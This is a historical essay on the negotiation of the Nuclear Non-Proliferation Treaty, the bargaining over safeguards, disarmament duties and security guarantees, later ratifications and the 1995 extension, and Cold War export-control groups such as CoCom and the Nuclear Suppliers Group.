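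West Germany had bargained hard throughout. In February 1967 Kiesinger publicly accused the superpowers of "nuclear complicity", and in April State Department intelligence analysts suspected that his government was trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame. Rusk then wrote to the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, promising to supply enriched uranium or plutonium for West German reactors, subject to safeguards and legislation. In July 1968 President Lyndon Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty.

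### Johnson's offer to admit inspectors

In February 1967, officials in Foster's agency proposed that the United States open its own civilian plants to IAEA inspection to make safeguards easier for other countries to accept. They told the West Germans that the offer would lapse if other countries refused inspection. Canada had indicated that it might drop its objection if the United States and Britain accepted safeguards when the treaty opened for signature.

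Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, promising to admit the IAEA to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance" (quoted in Hibbs 2013, *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*). Britain made a matching offer within days, also with a national security exception. Gromyko had already told Rusk that inspection in the Soviet Union was out of the question. He acknowledged that the treaty was discriminatory and thought governments should simply say so.

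Both offers excluded the plants that made material for bombs, so inspectors could learn nothing about the size of either arsenal. Earlier that year, Washington had also told London that it did not intend to include uranium enrichment plants, because it did not want the technology to spread. Johnson did not mention this exception in his public offer.

Inspecting American civilian plants would verify very little, because the United States had not promised to forgo bombs and could take material for them from its military plants. West Germany had made that promise, so inspectors there would check whether material was missing from civilian plants. The American offer was therefore an attempt at reciprocity, under which American manufacturers would face the same inspections as German ones and the same risk to their secrets.

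In practice the burden of inspection stayed unequal. All five nuclear powers that joined the treaty eventually made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, and the American and British agreements came closest to what Johnson had promised. But Hibbs explains that the agency has carried out very few of the inspections these agreements allow, because they cost money and add almost no assurance. Johnson had offered access but no money to pay for inspections, and the IAEA calculated in the 1990s that covering all civilian nuclear activities in those countries would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget.

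### What Mexico asked for

The non-aligned countries cared more about disarmament than about industrial secrets. India and Sweden wanted a package in which the nuclear powers would also stop producing fissile material for weapons, ban all nuclear tests and reduce their arsenals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that these conditions would make a treaty impossible.

Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, describes how the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, got round this in September 1967 by proposing a duty to negotiate. Castañeda thought that insisting on specific measures was "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of a treaty, though he admitted that a duty to negotiate was an "imperfect obligation". His text placed the duty on the nuclear powers and listed what they should negotiate, including a complete test ban and the elimination of their stockpiles.

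The superpowers accepted the duty to negotiate and dropped the list. Their January draft also extended the duty to every party, so Mexico would be as responsible for negotiating as the Soviet Union. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, conceded that governments could hardly bind themselves in law to reach an agreement, and concentrated on tightening the wording. The January draft had mentioned only "disarmament", without any urgency. In March the superpowers specified nuclear disarmament and added that the arms race should end "at an early date".

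Article V dealt with peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Because a device for digging a canal is also a bomb, the treaty forbade non-nuclear states to build one. The August draft said in its preamble that the nuclear powers should provide the benefits cheaply, without charging for research. Mexico asked for this to be put in an operative article, and in May 1968 the superpowers added that an international body with enough non-nuclear members should handle requests, and that talks on the arrangements should start soon. Brazil wanted to make its own devices but won no concession. The idea proved impractical, so the nuclear powers never had to provide the service on any scale.

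Mexico had more lasting success with Article IV. The August draft gave states a right to contribute to the peaceful use of nuclear energy elsewhere. Mexico wanted a duty, and the final text gives one to parties "in a position to do so". The May revision extended the right of exchange to cover equipment and materials as well as information, and asked parties to consider the needs of developing areas. The revision set no amounts, and each supplier can judge what it is in a position to give. Mexico also obtained an article confirming that countries could set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons, as Latin America had just done.

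Requests that called for a definite sacrifice fared worse. When Mexico asked in May 1968 for negotiations to halt the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons, the State Department objected that checking this would mean standing guard over every weapon. In August 1967 the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had suggested that the nuclear powers sell fissile material to other countries below the market price and put part of the proceeds into a UN development fund. The American delegation privately called this an expensive "bribe". The scheme would have given recipients a measurable benefit and made the nuclear powers give up some of their material, but neither superpower wanted it.

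### Twenty-five years and a way out

Both superpowers wanted the treaty to be permanent. West Germany suggested a term of five or ten years, and Chancellor Kiesinger said he had a responsibility to younger Germans. The Italian delegate called a permanent treaty an "iron corset", and Japan wanted each country to be able to reconsider after about five years.

Rusk had a good argument against a short treaty term. If everyone knew the ban would end in five years, each country with the means would want to be close to a bomb by then, in case its neighbours were. It would have to start work well before the end, and other governments would see this and start even earlier. He told the Italian ambassador that the result would be "eight-month pregnancies and a crop of nuclear powers". This commitment problem among the recipients would exist even if they all trusted the United States.

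In January 1968 the superpowers agreed to an initial term of 25 years for the treaty. Italy had wanted each country to be free to leave when the term expired. Under Article X, a conference would instead decide by majority vote, binding on all members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers could veto amendments but not extension, so they would need the support of other members once, when the 25 years ended.

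Review conferences gave the other members more frequent opportunities to complain. West Germany and Japan had asked for a review every five years, and a Swedish amendment let a majority of members call one. Britain proposed that the reviews also cover the preamble's aims, which included disarmament. Harries found that British officials preparing to persuade West Germany described the review as a chance to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Myrdal asked what would happen if a conference decided that progress had been unsatisfactory. Sweden tried and failed to make lack of disarmament an explicit reason for leaving the treaty, so a review could embarrass a nuclear power but not penalise it.

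A country could still leave the treaty if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, but it had to give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council. West Germany wanted a right to leave at once if another country threatened it with nuclear weapons, but did not get it.

The right to withdraw made the treaty safer for the countries that accepted it, but it also increased the danger to others. In May 1968 a State Department study by the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" by stockpiling fissile material and practising with conventional explosives under the treaty. It could then withdraw and assemble a bomb quickly. Article IV protected much of this work as long as the country gave it a peaceful purpose. Rosecrance thought that Washington could do little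 to stop such preparations, and that its best protection was to keep its forces and alliances abroad so that exposed countries would feel less need for a bomb.

### Security promises and India's refusal

India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. A promise not to build a bomb would leave India permanently weaker than its neighbour unless another country protected it. But India was non-aligned and did not want to join an alliance to get that protection.

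In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed that nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none on their territory. The United States refused because the promise would not protect allies that hosted such weapons, such as West Germany. American officials preferred a promise not to use them against any non-nuclear member unless it was taking part in an attack backed by a nuclear power. A Soviet diplomat objected that this wording would prohibit a Soviet nuclear attack on West Germany. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any such promise, and neither version went into the treaty.

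India would have gained little from either version, since China was not going to join. It wanted a promise of help. The Soviet Union gave Indian officials a draft declaration in February 1967, and they complained that it covered nuclear attacks but not threats. In April, Moscow extended the draft to cover threats and added a reference to the right of self-defence. L. K. Jha, secretary to the Indian prime minister, then asked both superpowers for a firmer promise of prompt action to "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat, whatever the merits of the dispute. Moscow rejected his draft. Rusk told Gromyko that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India's signature.

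Security Council Resolution 255, of 19 June 1968, closely follows the Soviet draft of April 1967. It recognises that if a non-nuclear state suffered nuclear aggression or the threat of it, the Council, and above all its nuclear members, "would have to act immediately" under the UN Charter. It also welcomes the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to provide or support immediate assistance to any treaty member that suffered such an attack or threat. Ten members voted for it, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

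India had good reasons to find this inadequate. Any permanent member could veto action, so a single nuclear power could protect an attacker. The resolution did not specify what assistance would come, and reserved it for countries that had joined the treaty. M. C. Chagla, the foreign minister, had told Foster that China could bomb India out of existence before the United Nations finished debating. Gromyko had reassured Rusk that the Soviet proposal did not go beyond existing duties under the Charter, so India was being asked to give up its nuclear option in return for a promise it already had.

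Even a better guarantee might not have won India over. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that a refusal to sign would probably lead Canada's parliament to demand a review of its economic aid to India and the two countries' nuclear cooperation. She replied that she had considered this, but that with "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping the option of a bomb, according to an American embassy report in the National Security Archive collection. Harries judges that India was already moving towards weapons by the mid-1960s. Its demands for disarmament could therefore have been both sincere and a convenient excuse, but Gandhi's answer is strong evidence that pressure alone was not enough to make India sign.

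The drafters also made sure that India could not join as a nuclear power. The United States had first proposed to define a nuclear power as any country that had exploded a device by the day the treaty opened for signature. Britain and Canada noticed that India could test a device before that day and then sign with a nuclear power's full privileges, so the final text counts only countries that had exploded one before 1 January 1967.

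### The vote and what the leaders owed

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and Argentina, Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. West Germany had no vote because it was not yet a UN member. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July, and more than 50 countries signed that day.

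The vote for the treaty is weak evidence that governments trusted the nuclear powers. American officials had planned in April to stop India and other countries that were close to building a bomb from influencing the "overwhelming majority" that had no prospect of building one. A country in that majority gave up almost nothing and gained a restraint on its neighbours. Voting yes also committed some governments to little. Israel voted for the treaty while moving towards a bomb, and Japan voted for it but declined to co-sponsor the resolution.

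The nuclear powers accepted some firm duties. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone, though none of the three that negotiated the treaty wanted to. Article III constrained them more, because it forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards. The Soviet Union had been exporting reactors without requiring inspection and would have to end that practice. But this rule also served the nuclear powers' interest in keeping other states from building bombs, and the importing countries had to accept the inspectors.

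Their promises about technology and disarmament were much looser. A nuclear power can send little equipment abroad and say that it is not in a position to send more, or enlarge its arsenal and say that it is still negotiating in good faith. The two superpowers were building thousands of warheads when they signed, and Article VI did not require them to stop by any date. The inspection offers and Resolution 255 were outside the treaty.

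Harries argues that most countries accepted these terms because the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them more than the treaty's unfairness did. This explanation fits the negotiating record better than the idea that the leading powers' concessions made their offer credible. Each non-nuclear state relied mainly on the restraint of other non-nuclear states, and IAEA inspectors could check that restraint. The main exception was the vote on extension after 25 years, which gave the other members a decision that no nuclear power could block.

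## Who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who refused, and the 1995 extension

The NPT came into force in March 1970 and had 97 members by the end of 1975, according to CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019). Most of them could not have built a bomb. The decisions of governments that could have built one are more revealing. Several of those governments signed early but put off ratification for years.

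| State | Joined | Main objection or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | January 1970 | Wanted firmer disarmament duties |
| South Korea | April 1975 | Secret weapons programme |
| West Germany | May 1975 | Terms of inspection for EURATOM |
| Italy | May 1975 | Officials who wanted to keep the nuclear option |
| Japan | June 1976 | Terms of inspection; mixed signals from Washington |
| China | March 1992 | Saw the treaty as protecting a superpower monopoly |
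| France | August 1992 | Independence from the superpowers |
| India | Never | Discrimination, China, weak guarantees |

### West Germany and the threat of abandonment

West Germany signed in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. His government said it was relying on NATO for its security and would ratify only after EURATOM and the IAEA had agreed how to divide the inspections, which they did in 1973. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, found from American cables that the West German parliament had approved ratification before India's nuclear test in May 1974. West Germany then had to wait for Italy, because the inspection agreement could not take effect until all the EURATOM states it covered had joined.

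None of these conditions required the superpowers to disarm. Bonn wanted to be sure of its protection and its nuclear industry.

Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, gives a harsher explanation for German restraint. He argues that an ally in danger will want its own bomb however firm its protector's promises are, because the protector may change its mind. The protector therefore has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb, and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works when the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the case convincing and cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

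Miller also asks how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. President Johnson's decision to drop the multilateral force seems to have revived West German interest in a bomb, even though American troops stayed. Miller suggests that the allies that started weapons programmes did not expect to be threatened, because Washington had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

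Earlier threats may well have persuaded West Germany to give up the bomb, but they don't explain why it signed the treaty when it did. In January 1969 President Richard Nixon told his National Security Council that there was to be "no arm twisting" over the treaty. A week later, officials received a written order to dissociate the United States from any plan to press other countries to sign. West Germany signed nine months after that order.

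### How India's test changed the cost of staying out

India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. O'Mahoney shows that the test at first made it harder to get other countries to ratify the treaty. Opponents in Italy and Japan argued that the treaty had failed and that their countries should keep their nuclear options open. But the test also alarmed the United States and Canada, which began using nuclear supplies as leverage to get countries to ratify.

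Fred Iklé, who ran the American arms control agency, proposed concentrating on Italy and Japan because both were close to a decision. He thought ratification would also make it harder domestically for a government to decide later to build the bomb.

In Italy, two senior diplomats, Roberto Gaja and Roberto Ducci, led the resistance to ratification. In May 1974 Ducci saw no sign that delay would affect American fuel deliveries. By January 1975 Iklé was warning an Italian diplomat that Congress might obstruct nuclear cooperation and credits, which Italy wanted for new power stations after the oil crisis. In March Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, went further and refused to consider a uranium contract until Italy had ratified. Italy tried to get the protection of the EURATOM inspection agreement without joining the treaty, but the other parties refused.

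Italy ratified that spring. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told one of his ambassadors that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification of the NPT". Moro had less reason in private than in public to invent foreign pressure as an excuse for an unpopular decision. Gaja and Ducci never changed their minds, but the pressure worked because it got the attention of the ministers above them.

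The dates in O'Mahoney's account suggest that Canada, rather than the United States, got South Korea to ratify the treaty. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet decided to sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified, and the Canadian foreign minister put this in writing on 6 January 1975. Within weeks South Korean diplomats in Vienna were asking how the treaty's safeguards worked, though they had previously met any mention of the treaty with "little more than blank stare". On 26 February a Canadian diplomat reported that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. Several scholars credit Washington because a senator introduced a resolution to hold up a reactor loan on 7 March and South Korea ratified on 23 April, but the resolution came after Park's reported decision. Park's secret weapons programme continued until December 1976, so ratification was at first a way of buying a reactor.

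Japan's case is unusual because the American president privately advised it to delay ratifying the treaty. In January 1972 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked Nixon whether Japan should ratify, and said that only a question about inspections was holding it up. Nixon replied that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", then asked Sato to forget the remark. When Sato spoke of Japanese horror at nuclear weapons, Nixon said that "a sitting duck could easily become a Peking duck". A year later Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Sato that the advice to wait was still the policy and that he should ignore what other Americans said.

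Word spread, and Japanese opponents of the treaty began to argue that Washington did not want Japan to join. They gained another argument in 1974, when the United States offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which was a member. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had to reverse his own advice. In February 1975 his deputy formally told the Japanese ambassador that Japan should ratify as soon as possible, and in September Kissinger added that ratification would simplify American nuclear exports. Congress resisted the Egyptian and Israeli deals, and suppliers tightened their export rules. Japan ratified in June 1976, after a government representative had told parliament that staying outside the treaty would harm Japan's nuclear power industry.

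The evidence of outside influence is weaker for Japan than for South Korea. Japan was also negotiating its inspection terms with the IAEA in these years, and might have ratified once it was satisfied with them. But a Japanese disarmament ambassador thought in early 1975 that if Japan did not ratify then, it never would.

In all three countries the suppliers lowered *A*, the value of staying out, without making the nuclear powers' promises more believable. Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance*, which Paul van Hooft discussed in an H-Diplo roundtable, reaches a similar view by comparing American allies. Lanoszka argues that American coercion matters less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence does more to stop a weapons programme.

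### Governments that pressure did not move

Sweden had worked on a bomb since the 1940s. Its parliament gave up the option in 1968, after years of argument about whether a small arsenal would deter the Soviet Union or invite an attack, and whether the money would be better spent on conventional forces. Sweden ratified the treaty in January 1970, though it had failed to get the disarmament measures Alva Myrdal wanted. It had already decided against the bomb, so it gave up little by joining a treaty that restrained other states.

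India's refusal did have consequences. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation after the 1974 test and later ended it, but India had its own uranium and engineers, as Homi Bhabha had intended. India's reasons for refusing in 1968 also remained. China stayed outside the treaty for more than two decades and then joined with the privileges of a nuclear power, which India could not have because of the treaty's cut-off date.

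France told the United Nations in 1968 that it would not sign the treaty but would behave exactly as if it had. It objected that the treaty did nothing about existing arsenals, and President Charles de Gaulle did not want the superpowers writing rules for France. The promise did not stop France from helping Pakistan and South Korea build reprocessing plants in the 1970s. France ended that help after the main suppliers had agreed on restraint. China denounced the treaty as a way to preserve a superpower monopoly.

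France and China both announced in 1991 that they would join the treaty. The Cold War was ending, inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret programme, and China was trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square. Both joined as recognised nuclear powers, so neither had to give up any warheads or accept compulsory inspection. Their decision to join is therefore poor evidence that they had come to trust the superpowers.

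### Did the superpowers enforce the treaty together?

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers had to coerce some states into compliance, and that this was feasible only because most states complied willingly in return for the treaty's benefits. The superpowers also had to act together. Both had seen the spread of nuclear weapons disrupt their alliances, and cooperation let them share the burden and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman support this with the negotiating record and a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

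In the late 1970s, Soviet officials detected preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and told Washington, and American leaders pressed South Africa to stop (Gibbons 2021, *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). The Soviet Union needed American help to restrain South Africa because the country had closer ties to the West.

But the superpowers did not enforce the treaty consistently. Nixon's advice to Sato was the opposite of collusion, and Canada, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a superpower's influence, did more than either superpower to bring in South Korea. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He thinks the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. He argues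 that they put Cold War strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, quotes President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of Pakistan's bomb programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

Collusion fits the drafting of the treaty and the South African episode well, but it explains much less about the ratifications of 1975 and 1976, which depended on who sold reactors and uranium.

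### Does membership restrain anyone?

If most members never wanted a bomb, the fact that they don't have one is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them. In an invented example of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in nuclear weapons and join the treaty. The other ten stay out, and five of them build a bomb. The proliferation rate is then 0% among members and 50% among non-members, even if the treaty has no effect. This is selection bias, because the countries that joined already differed from those that did not.

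*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes three types of member. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, under pressure or to get technology, and then inspections and possible sanctions made it harder to pursue. The third type joined under one government, and a later government regretted it. Researchers cannot sort members into these types from the data, because a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it.

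In a 2004 working paper, *Leaders and Laggards*, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied which countries joined the treaty. According to O'Mahoney, they considered a wide range of economic, security and political motives and how these might interact. For instance, they looked at whether a defence pact matters more to a country in a dangerous region, or energy needs matter more to an industrial one. The interaction between energy needs and industry is worth testing because Italy and Japan both needed imported fuel for large nuclear programmes.

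Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested the effect of treaty membership on nuclear proliferation in a 2016 article. Of the 13 earlier statistical results they summarised, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven were mixed or showed no significant relationship. They matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with similar ones outside it, using each country's estimated likelihood of ratifying and other characteristics, and then ran a regression on the matched sample. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

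The difference is large, but matching removes only bias from things researchers can measure. Suppose two countries have the same wealth, rivals and estimated chance of ratifying, but one government has secretly decided against the bomb. If it joins and the other doesn't, the comparison will make the treaty appear to have caused a decision the government had already made. CSIS notes that, according to Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks, such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. It considers their study the best statistical evidence so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. Kaplow points out in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that most studies also assume the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, though they may have changed.

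In 2009 Fuhrmann found that, on average, treaty members were no more likely than other countries to receive civilian nuclear technology, and were perhaps less likely to sign cooperation agreements. This seems to show that suppliers did not reward membership. But O'Mahoney suggests that the countries most afraid of losing supplies ratified before anyone cut them off. If so, selection could hide the threat's effect, because the countries it persuaded would never appear in the data as having been cut off.

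The evidence suggests that the treaty restrained some governments, though by less than the raw comparison between members and non-members implies. Members knew that inspectors would probably notice if they moved declared material, and that leaving would alarm their neighbours. These pressures did not stop Iraq, which stayed in the treaty and hid its weapons work.

### The vote that came after 25 years

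Countries without nuclear weapons used the review conferences, held every five years, to demand disarmament, and above all a treaty banning all nuclear tests. ACRONYM's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), a report by a British disarmament institute, describes how disputes over disarmament prevented a final declaration in 1980 and 1990. The treaty stayed in force even when a conference failed. In 1985 the conference president secured a declaration by printing the opposing views on a test ban side by side.

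Unlike earlier conferences, the one in April and May 1995 had to decide on the treaty's extension, as Article X required. By then the treaty had 178 members. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to send their Soviet warheads to Russia.

Four of the five nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, as did their European allies and many non-aligned states. China would have accepted a long extension that was not indefinite. ACRONYM's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998) counts around 25 non-aligned states that preferred a shorter or renewable term, such as successive periods of 25 years, but they never united behind one proposal. They hoped to use each renewal to force concessions from the nuclear powers.

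So the supporters of an indefinite extension had the votes. What they lacked was agreement, and a treaty that a significant minority had opposed would have been weaker. South Africa and Canada worked on a package that would make the nuclear powers more accountable in return for permanence. On 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote, along with three other texts:

- A statement of principles called for a complete test ban by 1996, negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
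- A decision on reviews added preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a conference, and told them to discuss substance as well as procedure.
- A resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and urged every state in the region to join the treaty.

Late in the conference, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution to win over fourteen Arab states, led by Egypt. These states had complained that an indefinite extension would take away their option of threatening to end the treaty if nobody acted on Israel's nuclear weapons. The resolution set no deadline and included no way to make Israel comply.

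This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. The states without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage immediately and permanently, in exchange for promises that the nuclear powers would keep later, if at all. The extension was legally binding, but the promises were only political. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not come into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it. Negotiations on fissile material did not begin. Some non-aligned governments felt cheated as soon as the conference ended, and ACRONYM reports complaints about the nuclear powers' "victory arrogance".

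The states without nuclear weapons may have lost little leverage by agreeing to make the treaty permanent. A threat to let it lapse would have been believable only from states that preferred no treaty to one without disarmament, and few did. Egypt, for example, would have had to release Iran and Iraq from their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons in order to punish the United States over Israel. The CSSS JMCNS handbook says that many delegates thought the states without nuclear weapons had more to gain from the treaty than the nuclear powers did, and this helped the supporters of permanence.

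Still, the deadline seems to have pushed the nuclear powers to act. Test-ban negotiations began in January 1994, after decades of American and British delay. On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council passed new assurances for states without nuclear weapons. The end of the Cold War also made these steps easier, so the approaching vote was not the only cause. Some bargaining continued after the extension. In 2000 a group of states without nuclear weapons, including South Africa, got the five nuclear powers to accept further disarmament commitments. But the group had no renewal date to bargain with, and the nuclear powers could again delay acting on what they had promised.

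### Has slow disarmament weakened non-proliferation?

Many diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons say that the nuclear powers have broken their side of the bargain, and that other states will become less willing to keep theirs.

Failure to disarm is a poor explanation for why particular governments sought the bomb. Scheinman (2021) argues that security considerations were present in every recent case, alongside the survival of the ruling family in North Korea, political legitimacy in Iran and Pakistan, and prestige in India and Iran. He does not think that failures to disarm explain any of these cases. The explanation also fits the broad trend poorly. Treaty membership rose from 97 in 1975 to 133 in 1985 while the superpowers added thousands of warheads, and India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, after years of deep cuts. Matthew Kroenig compared the size of the American arsenal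 with other countries' nuclear behaviour in a 2016 study and found no relationship.

The better version of the argument concerns governments that don't want a bomb but whose help the treaty depends on. They have to accept stricter inspections, limit their exports and support sanctions, and they may do less of this if they think the rules are unfair. Jeffrey Knopf reviewed both sides in the journal *International Security* in 2012 and concluded that disarmament probably helps non-proliferation, but only modestly, as one influence among several.

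The 1990 review conference shows the effect and its size. Delegates had agreed on text urging the IAEA to carry out special inspections when it suspected a member of cheating. Mexico and other states then blocked the final declaration because the United States and Britain would not commit to negotiating a test ban, so the inspection text was not adopted either. Some members had the IAEA circulate it anyway. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq found the secret programme that the old system had missed, and in 1997 the agency's Board approved much stronger inspection powers, although the disarmament dispute was no closer to being settled.

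## Export controls and the offer to share missile defence, 1949 to 1996

Canada could use a reactor sale to bring South Korea into the NPT in 1975 because few other countries sold reactors. A seller acting alone usually has less influence, since the customer can buy elsewhere. Exporting countries try to solve this problem by forming supplier groups, in which they coordinate what they will sell and on what terms.

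Suppose two countries make the same machine, and a customer who may use it for weapons offers a contract worth 10. If the customer gets the machine, each country suffers harm worth 6. A country that sells alone gets 4, and the other gets −6. If both compete and each has an even chance of winning the contract, each can expect −1. If both refuse, each gets 0. Each country does better by trying to sell, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither tried than if both did.

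Members of a supplier group agree on a common list of sensitive goods, and each writes the list into its own export law. A company that wants to sell a listed item must apply to its government for a licence. Officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk of resale. In most groups they also tell other members about refusals, so that no other country supplies the buyer without knowing about the refusal. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a change to the list or the admission of a new member.

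The main export control groups have no treaty or court. A government that licenses a sale against the rules breaks only a political promise, and the other members can do little except complain or retaliate on their own. Importing countries usually have no say in the rules.

### How allies judged American control of CoCom

The United States and its allies formed the first of these groups, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", kept informal because some governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating in trade. Its members eventually included most of NATO, Japan and Australia. They met in Paris to negotiate control lists covering computers, telecommunications, metalworking machinery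 and power-generating equipment.

Although CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, the first embargo lists mostly reflected American priorities, because in 1949 the allies were still recovering from the war and depended on American aid (Bown 2023). ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* adds that Washington's influence also rested on the allies' trust in its security guarantees. The allies had much to lose by refusing, so their early agreement reveals little about what they thought of the embargo.

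As Western Europe recovered, its governments pressed for shorter embargo lists. Washington generally gave way in the later 1950s and the 1960s. Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well while the embargo was narrow. The allies shared the American fear of Soviet forces, and they gave up little because trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of their total trade.

Discipline weakened in the 1970s. A member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use, and during détente exceptions ran into the thousands each year. The United States also asked for exceptions, and President Nixon's administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. French firms later sold advanced milling machines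 that exceeded the CoCom limits. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for similar equipment, but changed its mind when it learned of the French sales. With the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, it supplied machines that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba's decision fits the two-seller example, because refusing did little to keep such equipment from the Soviet Union once a competitor was selling it.

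The worst quarrel came when the United States imposed export controls outside CoCom. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted goods that the committee allowed, including oil and gas equipment, to punish Soviet behaviour. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline, although their governments had approved the contracts. Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister warned of "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and Reagan withdrew it in November 1982.

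The allies therefore tolerated an American-led embargo on military technology in which each of them had a veto, but they would not accept American law overriding that veto to serve aims they had never agreed to. Lind and Mastanduno, who wrote with today's controls on AI chips in mind, stress CoCom's failures but also note that it lasted until 1994, a long time for an agreement that nobody could enforce.

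It is harder to tell how much CoCom slowed the Soviet military. In 1978 the official who had run the Pentagon's export controls, and so was not a neutral judge, estimated that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the embargo mattered less than Soviet factories' difficulty in absorbing what spies and smugglers brought home.

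### India's test and the London suppliers

India tested a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. India claimed that the explosion was peaceful. Its promises left some room for that claim because they did not explicitly ban peaceful explosions, but Canada had told India beforehand that it would regard any explosion as a violation.

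Some exporters that belonged to the NPT had already been meeting since 1971, in the Zangger Committee, to work out which exports required safeguards under Article III. Their "trigger list" named the items whose sale would trigger inspections. But France, which was selling the most dangerous equipment, was outside both the treaty and the committee.

Kissinger supported a new group that would include France, though without much enthusiasm. He worried about proliferation but also wanted to stop American officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). He had reason to want other suppliers to join, because if the United States alone tightened its export terms, it would lose sales to French and West German suppliers without stopping any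 country from getting a bomb.

Seven nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and the group later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Moscow was helping to write export controls with the same Western governments that were using CoCom to keep computers from it. France cooperated but did not want to seem to have given up its independence. The Wilson Center describes the resulting guidelines as being on a "lowest common denominator basis".

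The suppliers finished negotiating the guidelines in November 1975, according to a State Department memorandum to the White House (Springsteen 1975, in *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines*). A buyer of anything on the trigger list had to promise not to use it for any nuclear explosion, which closed the gap India had used. The buyer also had to accept IAEA safeguards on the item, protect it from theft and obtain consent before reselling it. The suppliers promised to exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

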